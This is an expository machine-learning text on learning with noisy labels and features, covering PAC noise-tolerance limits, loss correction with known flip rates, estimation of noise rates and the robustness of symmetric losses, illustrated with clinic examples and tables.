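When the labels are correct but yes-or-no features flip, the amount of noise a learner can tolerate depends on whether the features share one noise rate. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, prove that if every feature flips independently with the same probability p, a learner can find conjunctions for any p below one half, even if it doesn't know p.

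A count like the one for label noise makes this plausible. Every sick patient truly has all the features the disease requires, so each required feature is recorded as absent in a share p of sick patients. A feature that is truly absent in a share q of them is recorded as absent in a share p + (1 − 2p)q, which is higher. The required features therefore have the lowest share of recorded absences, and a learner can estimate p from that share. Keeping an unnecessary feature that ties with them does little harm, because almost all sick patients have it.

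Minimising disagreements, which is safe under symmetric label noise, tolerates only a little feature noise even in this case. To tolerate more, the learner has to use the structure of the noise in some other way.

If each feature has its own unknown noise rate, the lowest share of absences no longer identifies the required features. A feature missing from 20% of sick patients' records might be required but badly recorded, or not required and recorded perfectly. Goldman and Sloane prove that no learner can then tolerate noise rates above 2ε. According to Cheraghchi and colleagues, the proof constructs two situations with different targets but identical noisy data. A small version has two clinics with 1,000 patients each. In both, 400 patients have a fever and a rash, 400 have neither, 100 have only a fever and 100 have only a rash.

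- In clinic A, the patients with a fever are the sick ones. The fever records are wrong 20% of the time, and the rash records are always right.
- In clinic B, the patients with a rash are the sick ones. The rash records are wrong 20% of the time, and the fever records are always right.

Clinic A has 500 sick patients, of whom 400 have both symptoms and 100 have only a fever. After a fifth of the fever records flip, the 400 patients with both symptoms split into 320 recorded with both and 80 recorded with only a rash. The 100 with only a fever split into 80 recorded with only a fever and 20 recorded with neither symptom. Clinic B's sick patients have the same expected counts, and the two clinics' expected counts for healthy patients also match.

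| Recorded symptoms | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and rash | 320 | 20 |
| Fever only | 80 | 80 |
| Rash only | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 20 | 320 |

Both clinics' data follow this table, so the learner can't tell which clinic its data came from, however many patients are added. Whatever a rule predicts for a patient who truly has just one symptom, it is right in one clinic and wrong in the other. These patients make up 20% of the total, so the rule's error rates in the two clinics add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them is 10% or more. The learner therefore can't guarantee an error below 10%. With a noise rate of p instead of 20%, this limit becomes p/2, so the learner can guarantee an error of at most ε only if p is at most 2ε.

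A different loss would not help, because any training method given the same data from both clinics produces the same classifier for both. The example requires two nearly duplicate features, but these are common in medical records.

Goldman and Sloane call this kind of noise "nearly as harmful as malicious noise". Under malicious noise, an attacker sometimes gets to replace both the features and the label of an example. Diochnos gives the proof that no learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. In the proof, the attacker picks a type of patient that makes up a share ε of the population and adds wrongly labelled copies until that type has as many "sick" labels as "healthy" ones.

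| Noise | Limit on the rate | Limit when ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All labels flip at one rate | One half | 50% |
| All features flip at one unknown rate (conjunctions) | One half | 50% |
| Each feature flips at its own unknown rate | 2ε | 10% |
| An attacker replaces whole examples | ε/(1 + ε) | 4.8% |

A noise rate below 2ε doesn't guarantee success. Cheraghchi and colleagues note that the obvious method of trying every conjunction of up to k features works only for noise rates up to ε/(2k). With five features and an ε of 5%, the limit is 0.5%.

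### What changes when the rates are known

The learner can identify clinic A if it knows that fever records are wrong 20% of the time and rash records are always right. Each symptom is missing from 20% of sick patients' records. Recording errors fully explain the missing fevers, so every sick patient may have had a fever, but they can't explain the missing rashes, so the disease doesn't require a rash. Decatur and Gennaro proved that a learner that knows the noise rates can efficiently learn conjunctions and some more complex rules.

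Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, write that some upper bound on the rates would also be enough. A limit of 20% on every feature would not be enough, since both clinics satisfy it. A clinic could estimate the rates by recording the same patients twice. If the errors are independent, the two recorded values of a feature with a 20% error rate will differ for 32% of patients.

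Bshouty and colleagues study the case where every combination of features is equally common. Fever and rash would then be independent, so the two-clinic example could not occur. In this case, feature noise is equivalent to a kind of label noise, because pairing a corrupted input with the true input's label gives the same distribution as pairing the true input with the corrupted input's label. The learner in effect sees correct features with the label of a randomly chosen neighbour, so labels are more likely to be wrong where neighbouring inputs belong to different classes.

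Two rules are hard to tell apart if their labels are almost the same after averaging over each input's neighbours. Bshouty and colleagues define the "noisy distance" between two rules as half the average gap between these averages. They prove that any learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to 1/d, where d is the smallest noisy distance between rules that differ on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

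For parity rules, this number can be enormous. If 20 features matter and each flips 10% of the time, the parity of the recorded features matches the label in only 50.6% of cases, barely better than a coin toss. With 50 features, the advantage over a coin toss is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The class of all parities is therefore not PAC-learnable under such noise, even if the learner knows the rates exactly. By contrast, the 190,000 examples that suffice for 50 features with 40% of labels wrong would be easy to collect. Bshouty and colleagues also propose an algorithm for other rules under known noise, but a margin note in the posted paper marks a step in its proof as flawed.

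### When several rules fit the data

If the noise rates are unknown, a learner can still output a list of possible rules. Cheraghchi and colleagues require the list to include an accurate rule for every clean situation that could have produced the noisy data. For the two clinics, the list would be "sick if fever" and "sick if rash". A doctor could then choose between them by carefully examining a few patients who have only one of the symptoms.

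Their algorithm finds such a list for conjunctions of up to k features. Each feature can have its own unknown flip rate, as long as every rate is at least a fixed amount γ below one half. The algorithm also assumes that the true features are pairwise independent, which rules out near-duplicates like fever and rash. It keeps the features that look independent of one another among sick patients, then discards those whose recorded values barely differ between sick and healthy patients. It then lists every small conjunction of the remaining features. For fixed k, ε and γ, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the bound includes the factor (32k²/(ε⁵γ²))^k. With k = 2 and both ε and γ at 0.1, this factor is about 10^18, so the theorem is far from a practical guarantee.

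The list can also become too long to be useful. With k pairs of near-duplicate features, there are 2^k ways to choose the relevant feature from each pair, and all of them can produce the same noisy data. Cheraghchi and colleagues prove that for conjunctions of k features with a noise rate of 1/k, the list can have to grow exponentially with k if 1/k is above 8ε. Parity and majority rules can also require exponentially long lists.

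### Attackers, practical losses and noisy inputs in use

Malicious classification noise, in which an attacker can change only labels, may be less dangerous than its name suggests. The labels the attacker may change are chosen at random, and the attacker decides whether to change each one. Diochnos shows that the sample bound for random flips still suffices if the model class contains the target rule. Each time the attacker leaves one of these labels correct instead of flipping it, the target rule agrees with one more example, and no other rule can gain more than one agreement.

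Choosing which examples to attack makes a much bigger difference. Diochnos gives a case in which an attacker who changes slightly more than a share ε/2 of the labels can push the error to ε by creating a false majority in one part of the population. This error essentially reaches the limit from the previous section, which is twice the share of wrong labels. Varying flip rates can also make the computation harder. When the rates vary below a known cap, an efficient algorithm can learn linear rules with an error against the noisy labels at most slightly above the cap, a result Diochnos describes as a breakthrough. If the cap is 30%, the algorithm guarantees an error of at most about 30%, even if most inputs have far less noise.

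The limit of one half also doesn't automatically apply to the surrogate losses used in training. Blum (2022), in *Learning from noisy data, intro to SQ model*, warns that there may be a big gap between minimising hinge loss and minimising the error rate. Convex losses can fail at noise rates that the 0-1 loss tolerates.

The 2ε limit applies only if the goal is accuracy on clean inputs. If the two clinics keep using their unreliable records, it doesn't matter which symptom causes the disease. Predicting disease whenever the record shows a fever is wrong for 20% of patients in either clinic, and no other rule does better on those records.

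## Can the loss be corrected for noise whose rates are known?

If the clinic knows how often its labels are wrong, it can rewrite the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Correcting for feature noise in the same way requires much more information, and for some losses no such correction exists.

### Undoing the flips

As before, a sick patient's label flips with probability a and a healthy patient's with probability b. For a given score, write ℓ₊ for the loss when the label is +1 and ℓ₋ for the loss when it is −1. A sick patient should add ℓ₊ to the total, but her record has the label +1 with probability 1 − a and −1 with probability a. Natarajan and colleagues look for two new values, c₊ for patients recorded as sick and c₋ for patients recorded as healthy, that average out to the clean losses:

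(1 − a) c₊ + a c₋ = ℓ₊

b c₊ + (1 − b) c₋ = ℓ₋

The four coefficients form a two-by-two flip matrix. Inverting it gives

c₊ = [(1 − b) ℓ₊ − a ℓ₋] / (1 − a − b)

c₋ = [(1 − a) ℓ₋ − b ℓ₊] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose 20% of labels flip in each class and a sick patient has a score of 3. Her logistic loss is 0.049 with the label +1 and 3.049 with the label −1. The corrected losses are −0.951 and 4.049. Since her label is right 80% of the time, her average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.951) + 0.2 × 4.049 = 0.049, which is her loss on clean data.

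This works for every patient and every score, so the corrected loss, averaged over the noisy labels, equals the clean risk for every classifier. With enough data, minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore also minimises the clean risk, even if the model class is small. On artificial data with overlapping classes, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

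In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extend the method to any number of classes and call it backward correction. They multiply the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the flip matrix.

### What the correction costs

The corrected loss can be negative, and for the logistic loss it has no lower limit. The logistic losses for the two labels differ by the score, so at 20% noise the correction subtracts a third of the score from the loss when the label is +1 and adds a third when it is −1. A patient recorded as sick (+1) with a score of 30 gets a corrected loss of about −10.

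This matters when data are limited. Suppose a rule gives every patient a large score of size m, positive or negative, and disagrees with a share q of the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise at rate r, its average corrected loss is about

m (q − r) / (1 − 2r).

A perfect rule disagrees with about a share r of the labels, so its loss stays near zero. But a network that memorises every label disagrees with none of them (q = 0), and its loss keeps falling as its scores grow. Even a perfect linear rule has this problem if the sample contains fewer wrong labels than expected. The size of the scores must therefore be limited, and Natarajan and colleagues assume such a limit in their results for linear rules.

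The corrected loss also varies more. For the sick patient with a score of 3, it averages 0.049 but has a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for the uncorrected loss on the same noisy labels. At 40% noise, her two corrected values are −5.95 and 9.05, and the standard deviation is 7.3.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, give a bound on the cost for any corruption that some matrix can undo. Besides flipped labels, this covers missing labels and records that list several possible labels. With n examples and N rules to choose from, the clean risk exceeds the corrected training loss on average by at most

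M √(2 ln N / n),

where M is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. The correction doesn't change how the bound shrinks with n, only the constant in front. For the 0-1 loss, M is 1 without noise, 1.33 at 20% symmetric noise and 3 at 40%. Matching the noise-free bound therefore takes 1.8 times as many examples at 20% and nine times as many at 40%. (The bound in the previous section grew 25-fold at 40%. Both are upper limits from different proofs, so they need not agree.)

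In the earlier paper *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) use this to advise data buyers to rank sources by price times M² and buy from the lowest first. By this rule, a label with 40% noise is a better buy than one with 20% noise only if it costs less than about a fifth as much.

They also show that some increase in error is unavoidable. When two populations have the same markers but different shares of sick patients at each marker, label noise multiplies the difference between their data by 1 − a − b, whatever loss the learner uses. At 40% symmetric noise, the resulting lower bound on the error is the same for 1,000 noisy labels as for 200 clean ones.

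The last drawback is that a convex loss may stop being convex. The correction subtracts a multiple of the other label's loss, and subtracting a curve that bends upwards can leave one that bends downwards. At 20% noise, the corrected hinge loss for the label +1 has a slope of −1.33 for scores below −1, then −1.67 up to a score of 1, then −0.33. The slope of a convex curve never decreases, so this curve isn't convex. The logistic loss stays convex because its curves for the two labels have the same curvature at every score, and the corrected loss keeps that curvature. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the squared loss also stays convex. For the hinge loss, they propose minimising the largest convex function that lies below the corrected average, but this function is difficult to compute in general.

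### Correcting the predictions instead

Patrini and colleagues' second method, forward correction, adds the noise to the prediction instead of removing it from the loss. If the classifier gives a patient a probability p of being sick, the probability that her record lists her as sick is

q = (1 − a) p + b (1 − p).

Training then compares q with the recorded label. A score of 3 gives p = 0.953, which becomes q = 0.772 at 20% symmetric noise. The logistic loss is then 0.26 if the label is +1 and 1.48 if it is −1. Since q always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the loss lies between 0.22 and 1.61. One wrong record therefore can't dominate the total, and the loss can't fall without limit.

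Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. The sick patient's average loss is 0.50 instead of 0.049, so the noisy risk does not equal the clean risk. The two risks still have the same minimiser if the model class can represent the true class probability η(x). With unlimited data, the best q is the noisy probability η̃(x), and q equals η̃(x) when p = η(x). This requires a loss whose average is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one, such as the logistic or squared loss. If the model class is too small to represent η(x), forward correction and clean training can lead to different rules.

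A large network can still memorise wrong labels. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, because noise sets a minimum risk for any classifier. With 20% symmetric noise and classes that don't overlap, this minimum is 0.50. A network that memorises every label can reach a training loss of 0.22, so a training loss well below 0.50 is a sign of overfitting.

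Two other methods need no new loss formula. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data*, train on the noisy labels as usual and then apply the inverse of the flip matrix to the network's outputs. For two classes, this changes an output q to (q − b)/(1 − a − b). With the error rates in the Dublin diabetes records, an output of 0.45 becomes 0.51, which changes the prediction from healthy to sick. Their proof assumes unlimited data and classes that don't overlap. If the network has memorised a wrong label and outputs 0 or 1, the correction won't change its prediction.

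Natarajan and colleagues' other method weights each error according to the patient's recorded label. The weight is (1 + a − b)/2 for patients recorded as sick and (1 − a + b)/2 for those recorded as healthy, or 0.56 and 0.44 at the Dublin rates. This moves the boundary back to where η(x) is one half and keeps a convex loss convex. But under symmetric noise the weights are equal, so the method is the same as ordinary training and doesn't help a linear model whose convex loss is sensitive to wrong labels.

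### Estimating the flip rates

Except in privacy schemes, someone has to estimate the rates, most directly by checking a sample of the labels. Patrini and colleagues did this for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, by comparing 50,000 carefully checked labels with their noisy versions. A network trained on the million noisy labels classified 68.9% of test images correctly without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction, a gain of less than one percentage point. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the noisy labels with forward correction and then on the clean ones.

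The rates can also be estimated without clean labels. Where every patient is sick, the share recorded as sick is 1 − a, and where every patient is healthy, it is b. Patrini and colleagues therefore train a network without correction, find the input with the highest predicted probability for each class, and read the flip rates from the network's outputs there. In most experiments they used the 97th percentile instead of the maximum. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also describes estimating the flip matrix from the outputs of an uncorrected network.

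The estimate is right if each class has some inputs that certainly belong to it and the network has learned the noisy probabilities accurately. Both assumptions can fail. If even the clearest cases are only 90% likely to be sick, then under 20% symmetric noise 74% of them are recorded as sick, and the estimate of a is 26% instead of 20%. If the network has memorised its labels, its highest outputs are close to 1 and the estimate is close to zero.

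Patrini and colleagues compared loss correction using the true noise rates with correction using estimated ones on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and film reviews (IMDB). In the image data, they changed 60% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as 2 to 7 or cat to dog. In CIFAR-100, they did this to every class. In the reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. The table gives the percentage of test labels predicted correctly. The CIFAR results come from single runs.

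| Data | No added noise | No correction | Backward, true rates | Forward, true rates | Backward, estimated | Forward, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| IMDB | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

With the true rates, forward correction removed most of the damage. Backward correction did worse in all four cases, although both methods are optimal with unlimited data. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical problems, or that the backward loss is harder to optimise. The backward loss also has no lower limit, which may contribute.

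With estimated rates, the results were much worse on the images but not on the reviews, probably because more than half of the labels in some image classes were wrong. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", the images with the highest probability of the label "cat" are dogs. The estimator then swaps the two names and gives a noise rate of 40%. No method could avoid this using the noisy labels alone, since the data would be the same if the names were exchanged and 40% of labels were wrong. Exchanging cats and dogs spoils two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, which fits the 77.6% for forward correction. In CIFAR-100, the same confusion can affect every class. The results in the true-rate columns therefore depend on information that the noisy labels don't contain.

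Smaller mistakes in the rates are less harmful. With enough data and a flexible model class, each of these corrections puts the boundary where η̃(x) = (1 − a + b)/2, with a and b set to the assumed rates. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and the boundary is still right, but the predicted probabilities are wrong.

For backward correction, overestimating the noise is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true symmetric rate is r and the assumed rate is s, the corrected loss is on average the same as the uncorrected loss under noise at rate (r − s)/(1 − 2s). Assuming 10% when the true rate is 20% leaves noise of 12.5%. Assuming 30% leaves a rate of −25%, so the average loss of a correctly classified patient includes a term that subtracts a quarter of her score. If the classes are well separated, training can then lower the loss without limit by raising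 the scores. Forward correction with the same mistake also leads to extreme scores, but its loss levels off.

### Why the same method fails for features

A theorem by Iacovissi and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) describes both kinds of noise in one framework. They treat noise as a random map that turns each clean example into a noisy one. A rule's noisy risk is its loss averaged over patients and over the errors in their records. Averaging over the errors first, separately for each patient, gives a function g(x, y), the rule's expected loss over all the corrupted versions of that patient. The noisy risk is then the average of g(x, y) over the clean distribution.

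For label noise, a sick patient with marker x has

g(x, +1) = (1 − a) ℓ(f(x), +1) + a ℓ(f(x), −1).

This depends only on her score f(x) and her label, so it is simply a different loss for the same rule. For feature noise with a sensor error e,

g(x, +1) = average over e of ℓ(f(x + e), +1).

The noise is now inside the rule, and g depends on the scores of other markers.

For example, suppose a sick patient has a marker of 9 and the sensor reads either 6 or 12, with equal probability. The rules f(x) = x − 7 and f(x) = 2(x − 8) both give her a score of 2 at her true marker, so under either rule her logistic loss is 0.13 without noise and averages 0.53 with 20% label noise. With the faulty sensor, her average loss is 0.66 under the first rule and 2.01 under the second, because the steeper rule gives a reading of 6 a score of −4 instead of −1. No loss based only on her true score and label can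 equal both numbers. Feature noise replaces each rule's loss at a point with an average over nearby points, and in this sense it changes the model class as well as the loss.

Iacovissi and colleagues prove versions of this result for different combinations of noise, stated in terms of the lowest risk achievable by any rule in the model class. Label noise that depends on the input still changes only the loss, but the new loss must also take x as an input. Feature noise changes the whole combination of loss and rule, whether or not it depends on the label. If both kinds of noise depend on both x and y, the equality still holds, but the two effects are harder to separate. All these theorems assume a bounded loss, so that the order of averaging doesn't matter. They compare expected losses, not results from limited data.

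The same paper then derives corrections by running the map backwards. For each noisy record, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the clean examples that could have produced it, and the corrected loss is the average clean loss over those examples. Unlike backward correction, this never makes a positive loss negative, but it requires the clean distribution as well as the noise. At 20% symmetric noise, a "healthy" label has an 83% chance of belonging to a sick patient where 95% of patients are sick, but only a 1.3% chance where 5% are. Computing these chances requires η(x), which is what the classifier was supposed to learn. (The paper writes the correction for class-conditional noise as a map on labels alone. As these figures show, it generally needs x too, a case that the theorem also covers.)

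For feature noise, the corrected loss averages over the possible true markers. In the earlier example, a patient with a reading of 8 had a true marker of 6, 8 or 10. If she is recorded as sick, the probabilities of these values are 4%, 56% and 40%, and her corrected loss combines the rule's losses at all three. Computing this loss requires the whole rule, not just its score at 8. Iacovissi and colleagues illustrate why with a small neural network that gives the same output over a whole region. A correction based only on the output must treat every reading in that region alike, although the losses at the true inputs may differ.

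Their correction for feature noise assumes a bounded loss, a known noise map, a known clean distribution and a model class that contains the best rule. It also assumes that the reversed noise map splits into one part for features and one for labels. They offer the correction as evidence that correcting feature noise is harder than correcting label noise, not as a practical tool.

### Correcting for a noisy sensor

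A clinic that plans to buy a better sensor needs the rule for accurate inputs. For the squared loss and a linear score, statisticians have a simple correction. Take the earlier example with two features, where sick patients average (1, 1), healthy ones average (−1, −1), and the second sensor adds an error e with variance 3. If w₂ is the weight on the second feature, the error changes the score by w₂e. When the squared loss is multiplied out, the terms containing e average to zero and the term containing e² averages to 3w₂². Noise has therefore added 3w₂² to the average loss, a penalty on large weights that people sometimes create on purpose by adding noise. The corrected loss subtracts it:

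(1 − y f(x̃))² − 3w₂²,

where x̃ stands for the noisy readings. Without the correction, training with unlimited data gives the weights (0.44, 0.11), the tilted rule from the earlier example. Statisticians call this shrinking of a badly measured feature's weight attenuation, or regression dilution. With the correction, the weights are (0.33, 0.33), which is the best rule for accurate inputs.

The clinic has to know the variance of the error, and a wrong value can be worse than no correction.

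| Assumed variance (true value 3) | Weights | Error on accurate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | (0.44, 0.11) | 11.3% |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.20) | 9.0% |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.33) | 7.9% |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 15.9% |
| 5 | No minimum | – |

Assuming a noise variance of 4 makes the second feature appear constant within each class, so the rule does not use the first feature. Assuming a variance of 5 makes the corrected loss fall without limit. As with backward correction for labels, overestimating the noise does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount.

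The squared loss is unusually easy to correct. A corrected loss must equal the clean loss when averaged over the sensor's errors. If those errors are normally distributed, no such function exists for the hinge loss or the 0-1 loss, because the averaging always produces a smooth function, while the hinge loss has a kink and the 0-1 loss has a jump.

The alternative is deconvolution, which first reconstructs the distribution of the true features in each class and then finds a classification rule for those distributions. A distribution's curve can be treated as a sum of waves of different lengths. A sensor error with a standard deviation of 1 reduces a wave 6 units long to 58% of its height, and a wave 2 units long to 0.7%. Restoring the shorter wave means multiplying it by about 140, which also multiplies any random variation in the sample at that length. Recovering fine details of the distribution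 therefore takes enormous amounts of data. Some noise distributions erase every wave below a certain length, and no amount of data can recover those waves. Label flips never cause this instability, because a label has only two values and the correction divides by one number, 1 − a − b.

Repeated measurements can replace some of this knowledge. If two readings of the same patient have independent errors and give the scores f₁ and f₂, the product (1 − y f₁)(1 − y f₂) averages to the clean squared loss, whatever the variance of the errors. Suppose a sick patient has a true score of 2, so her clean loss is 1, and each reading moves the score up or down by 1. The squared loss from one reading is 0 or 4, which averages 2. The product is 0 in three of the four combinations and 4 in the other, which averages 1.

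Natarajan and colleagues report that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) needed several noisy copies of each example when both features and labels were noisy. They also report that the 2011 techniques fail for losses with kinks, such as the hinge. For the squared loss, the clinic could measure just a sample of patients twice. Half the average squared difference between the two readings estimates the variance of the error, and the clinic could use that estimate for the other patients.

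## Which property of a loss protects it against wrong labels?

Correcting a loss requires noise rates that the clinic may not know. Some losses need no correction, because symmetric label noise doesn't change which rule minimizes their expected value. This holds because of a symmetry between the loss at z and the loss at −z that the common convex losses lack.

### How a convex loss fails

If a convex loss slopes downwards at a margin of zero, it slopes at least as steeply at every negative margin, so it grows at least linearly as the margin becomes more negative. A few confidently classified patients with flipped labels can therefore add more loss than many patients near the boundary, and training can lower the total loss by turning the boundary, even if that misclassifies other patients.

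Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that this can happen with only four examples. All four are positive, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with no offset. For some small number γ, the examples are:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two "penalizers" at (γ, −γ).

The rule "positive if x₁ is positive" classifies all four correctly, and γ is the smallest distance from its boundary.

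Suppose γ is 0.02, 10% of labels flip, and training minimises the logistic loss. Each example is labelled positive 90% of the time, so its average loss is lowest at a score of 2.2. A rule that uses only x₁ needs a weight of 110 to give the puller and the penalizers this score. But that weight also gives the large-margin example a score of 110, so each flipped copy of it adds a loss of 110. Using the second feature raises the puller's score with less added loss, although it lowers the penalizers' scores.

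| | Best rule using only x₁ | Best rule using both features |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2.49, 0) | (2.45, 9.27) |
| Score of the large-margin example | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Score of the puller | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Score of each penalizer | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average loss on noisy labels | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| Error on clean labels | 0% | 50% |

The rule in the last column has the lowest noisy risk of all linear rules without an offset, and it misclassifies both penalizers. Every rule that gets all four examples right has an average loss of at least 0.574. The hinge loss leads to the same mistake, with weights of (1, 9.8).

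### What the theorem covers

Long and Servedio's theorem applies to every "convex potential", a convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous slope, slopes downwards at a margin of zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ below 1/6 for which the minimiser misclassifies two of the four examples.

The theorem allows a different γ for each loss and each noise rate. In the logistic example, the rule fails at 10% noise when γ is below about 0.057, but at 1% noise it fails only when γ is below about 0.0085. Less noise therefore does harm only in more extreme data. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex losses can tolerate noise rates that are small enough relative to γ.

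The definition includes the logistic loss and the exponential loss, e^(−z). It excludes the hinge loss, which has a kink, and the squared loss, which rises again for margins above 1. But the hinge loss isn't robust to wrong labels either, as the example shows. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Manwani and Sastry found counterexamples for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses under symmetric noise.

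The paper's title refers to boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, usually adding one rule at a time. Stopping early is a common defence against noise, but Long and Servedio show that it can fail. They rotate the four points so that the very first step leads to the bad rule. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights can also fail, which they show with a different pair of points. (In that example the limit is so tight that the rule would make the same mistake on clean labels, so noise is not really the cause.)

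They also tested boosting on 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features, designed to imitate the four points. Before noise is added, a majority vote of the features classifies every example correctly. With 10% of labels flipped, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examines LogitBoost on the same kind of data. After 100 rounds, LogitBoost gave large weights to the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penalizer.

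### The symmetry condition

Suppose symmetric noise flips labels at rate r. An example with a clean margin of z has a noisy margin of z with probability 1 − r and −z with probability r, so its average loss is

(1 − r) ℓ(z) + r ℓ(−z).

Now suppose that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C for every z. Replacing ℓ(−z) with C − ℓ(z) gives

(1 − 2r) ℓ(z) + rC.

Averaging over all examples then gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2r) × clean risk + rC.

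If r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so the rule with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. This holds for any model class and any distribution of patients, and it doesn't require knowing r. Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreements is the special case of the 0-1 loss, where C = 1. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proves noise tolerance for the 0-1 loss, and Ghosh and colleagues generalise the result to every symmetric loss.

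The table gives ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) for three margins. A symmetric loss has the same sum at all of them.

| Loss | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 10 | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (one half at z = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hinge | 2 | 3 | 11 | No |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.25 | 10.00 | No |
| Squared | 2 | 10 | 202 | No |

Mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability given to the recorded label, also has this property. When there are two classes and the usual logistic function converts scores into probabilities, it is identical to the sigmoid loss.

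A symmetric loss, one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C, needs no correction for symmetric noise. Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss becomes (ℓ(z) − rC)/(1 − 2r), which is the original loss rescaled and shifted, so minimising either one gives the same rule. As before, though, the factor 1 − 2r raises the number of examples needed.

### What goes wrong without symmetry

Any loss can be split into two parts:

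ℓ(z) = ½[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)] + ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

A binary classification loss can be split into a part that changes sign when the label flips and a part that is the same for both labels. Symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability r, multiplies the expected value of the first part by 1 − 2r and leaves the second unchanged.

For the logistic loss, the first part is −z/2, which rewards correct predictions. The second part grows with the absolute value of the score, so it penalises confidence in either direction. At 40% label noise, the reward shrinks to a fifth of its noise-free value, while the penalty stays the same. In Long and Servedio's example, a large weight on x₁ raises the loss too much because of this penalty.

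*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proves that this split exists for any number of classes and is unique up to constants. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all possible labels. For the squared error between a network's predicted probabilities and the label, this gives mean absolute error.

The squared loss shows that a loss can tolerate noise without being symmetric. Its two parts are −2z and 1 + z². With a linear score, multiplying all the weights by 1 − 2r restores the balance between them, so noise shrinks the best weights without changing any prediction. Manwani and Sastry prove this for symmetric noise and linear rules with an offset. They also prove that the direction found by Fisher's linear discriminant survives. (The failure of LDA described earlier came from its offset.)

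But a loss that tolerates noise can still be inaccurate, because tolerance only means that it does as well with noisy labels as with clean ones. In the four-point example, the squared loss gives weights of about (1.05, 5.44) on clean labels and misclassifies both penalizers. Label noise of 10% multiplies these weights by 0.8, and the error stays at 50%.

A stronger guarantee is that, on every distribution, label noise preserves the loss's ranking of all rules, including rules that choose their scores at random. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a loss has this property exactly when it is symmetric.

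### Several classes and uneven noise

With k classes, Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if its values for all k possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the prediction. Let symmetric noise change a share r of labels, with each wrong label equally likely. An example with a clean loss of L keeps its label with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it gets one of the other k − 1 labels, whose losses add up to C − L. Its average noisy loss is therefore

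(1 − r)L + r(C − L)/(k − 1) = [1 − rk/(k − 1)]L + rC/(k − 1).

The factor in front of L is positive as long as r is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% with ten classes. Oyen and colleagues give this same value as the tipping point for uniform noise.

Networks usually turn their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Under mean absolute error, the loss for each label is one minus its probability, so the losses for all k labels always add up to k − 1. Cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss to several classes, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. Its sum over all the labels varies with the probabilities. With three classes, the sum is 3.3 if the network gives each class one third, and 9.2 if it gives them 98%, 1% and 1%.

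Symmetry alone does not protect a loss against class-conditional noise. If sick patients' labels flip with probability a and healthy patients' labels with probability b, a symmetric loss for two classes averages (1 − 2a)ℓ(z) + aC for a sick patient and (1 − 2b)ℓ(z) + bC for a healthy one. When a and b differ, the noise changes how much each class counts relative to the other. With the error rates in the Dublin diabetes records, sick patients count 0.71 times as much as they would with clean labels, and healthy patients 0.95 times. This reweighting moved the threshold on η(x) to 0.57 earlier.

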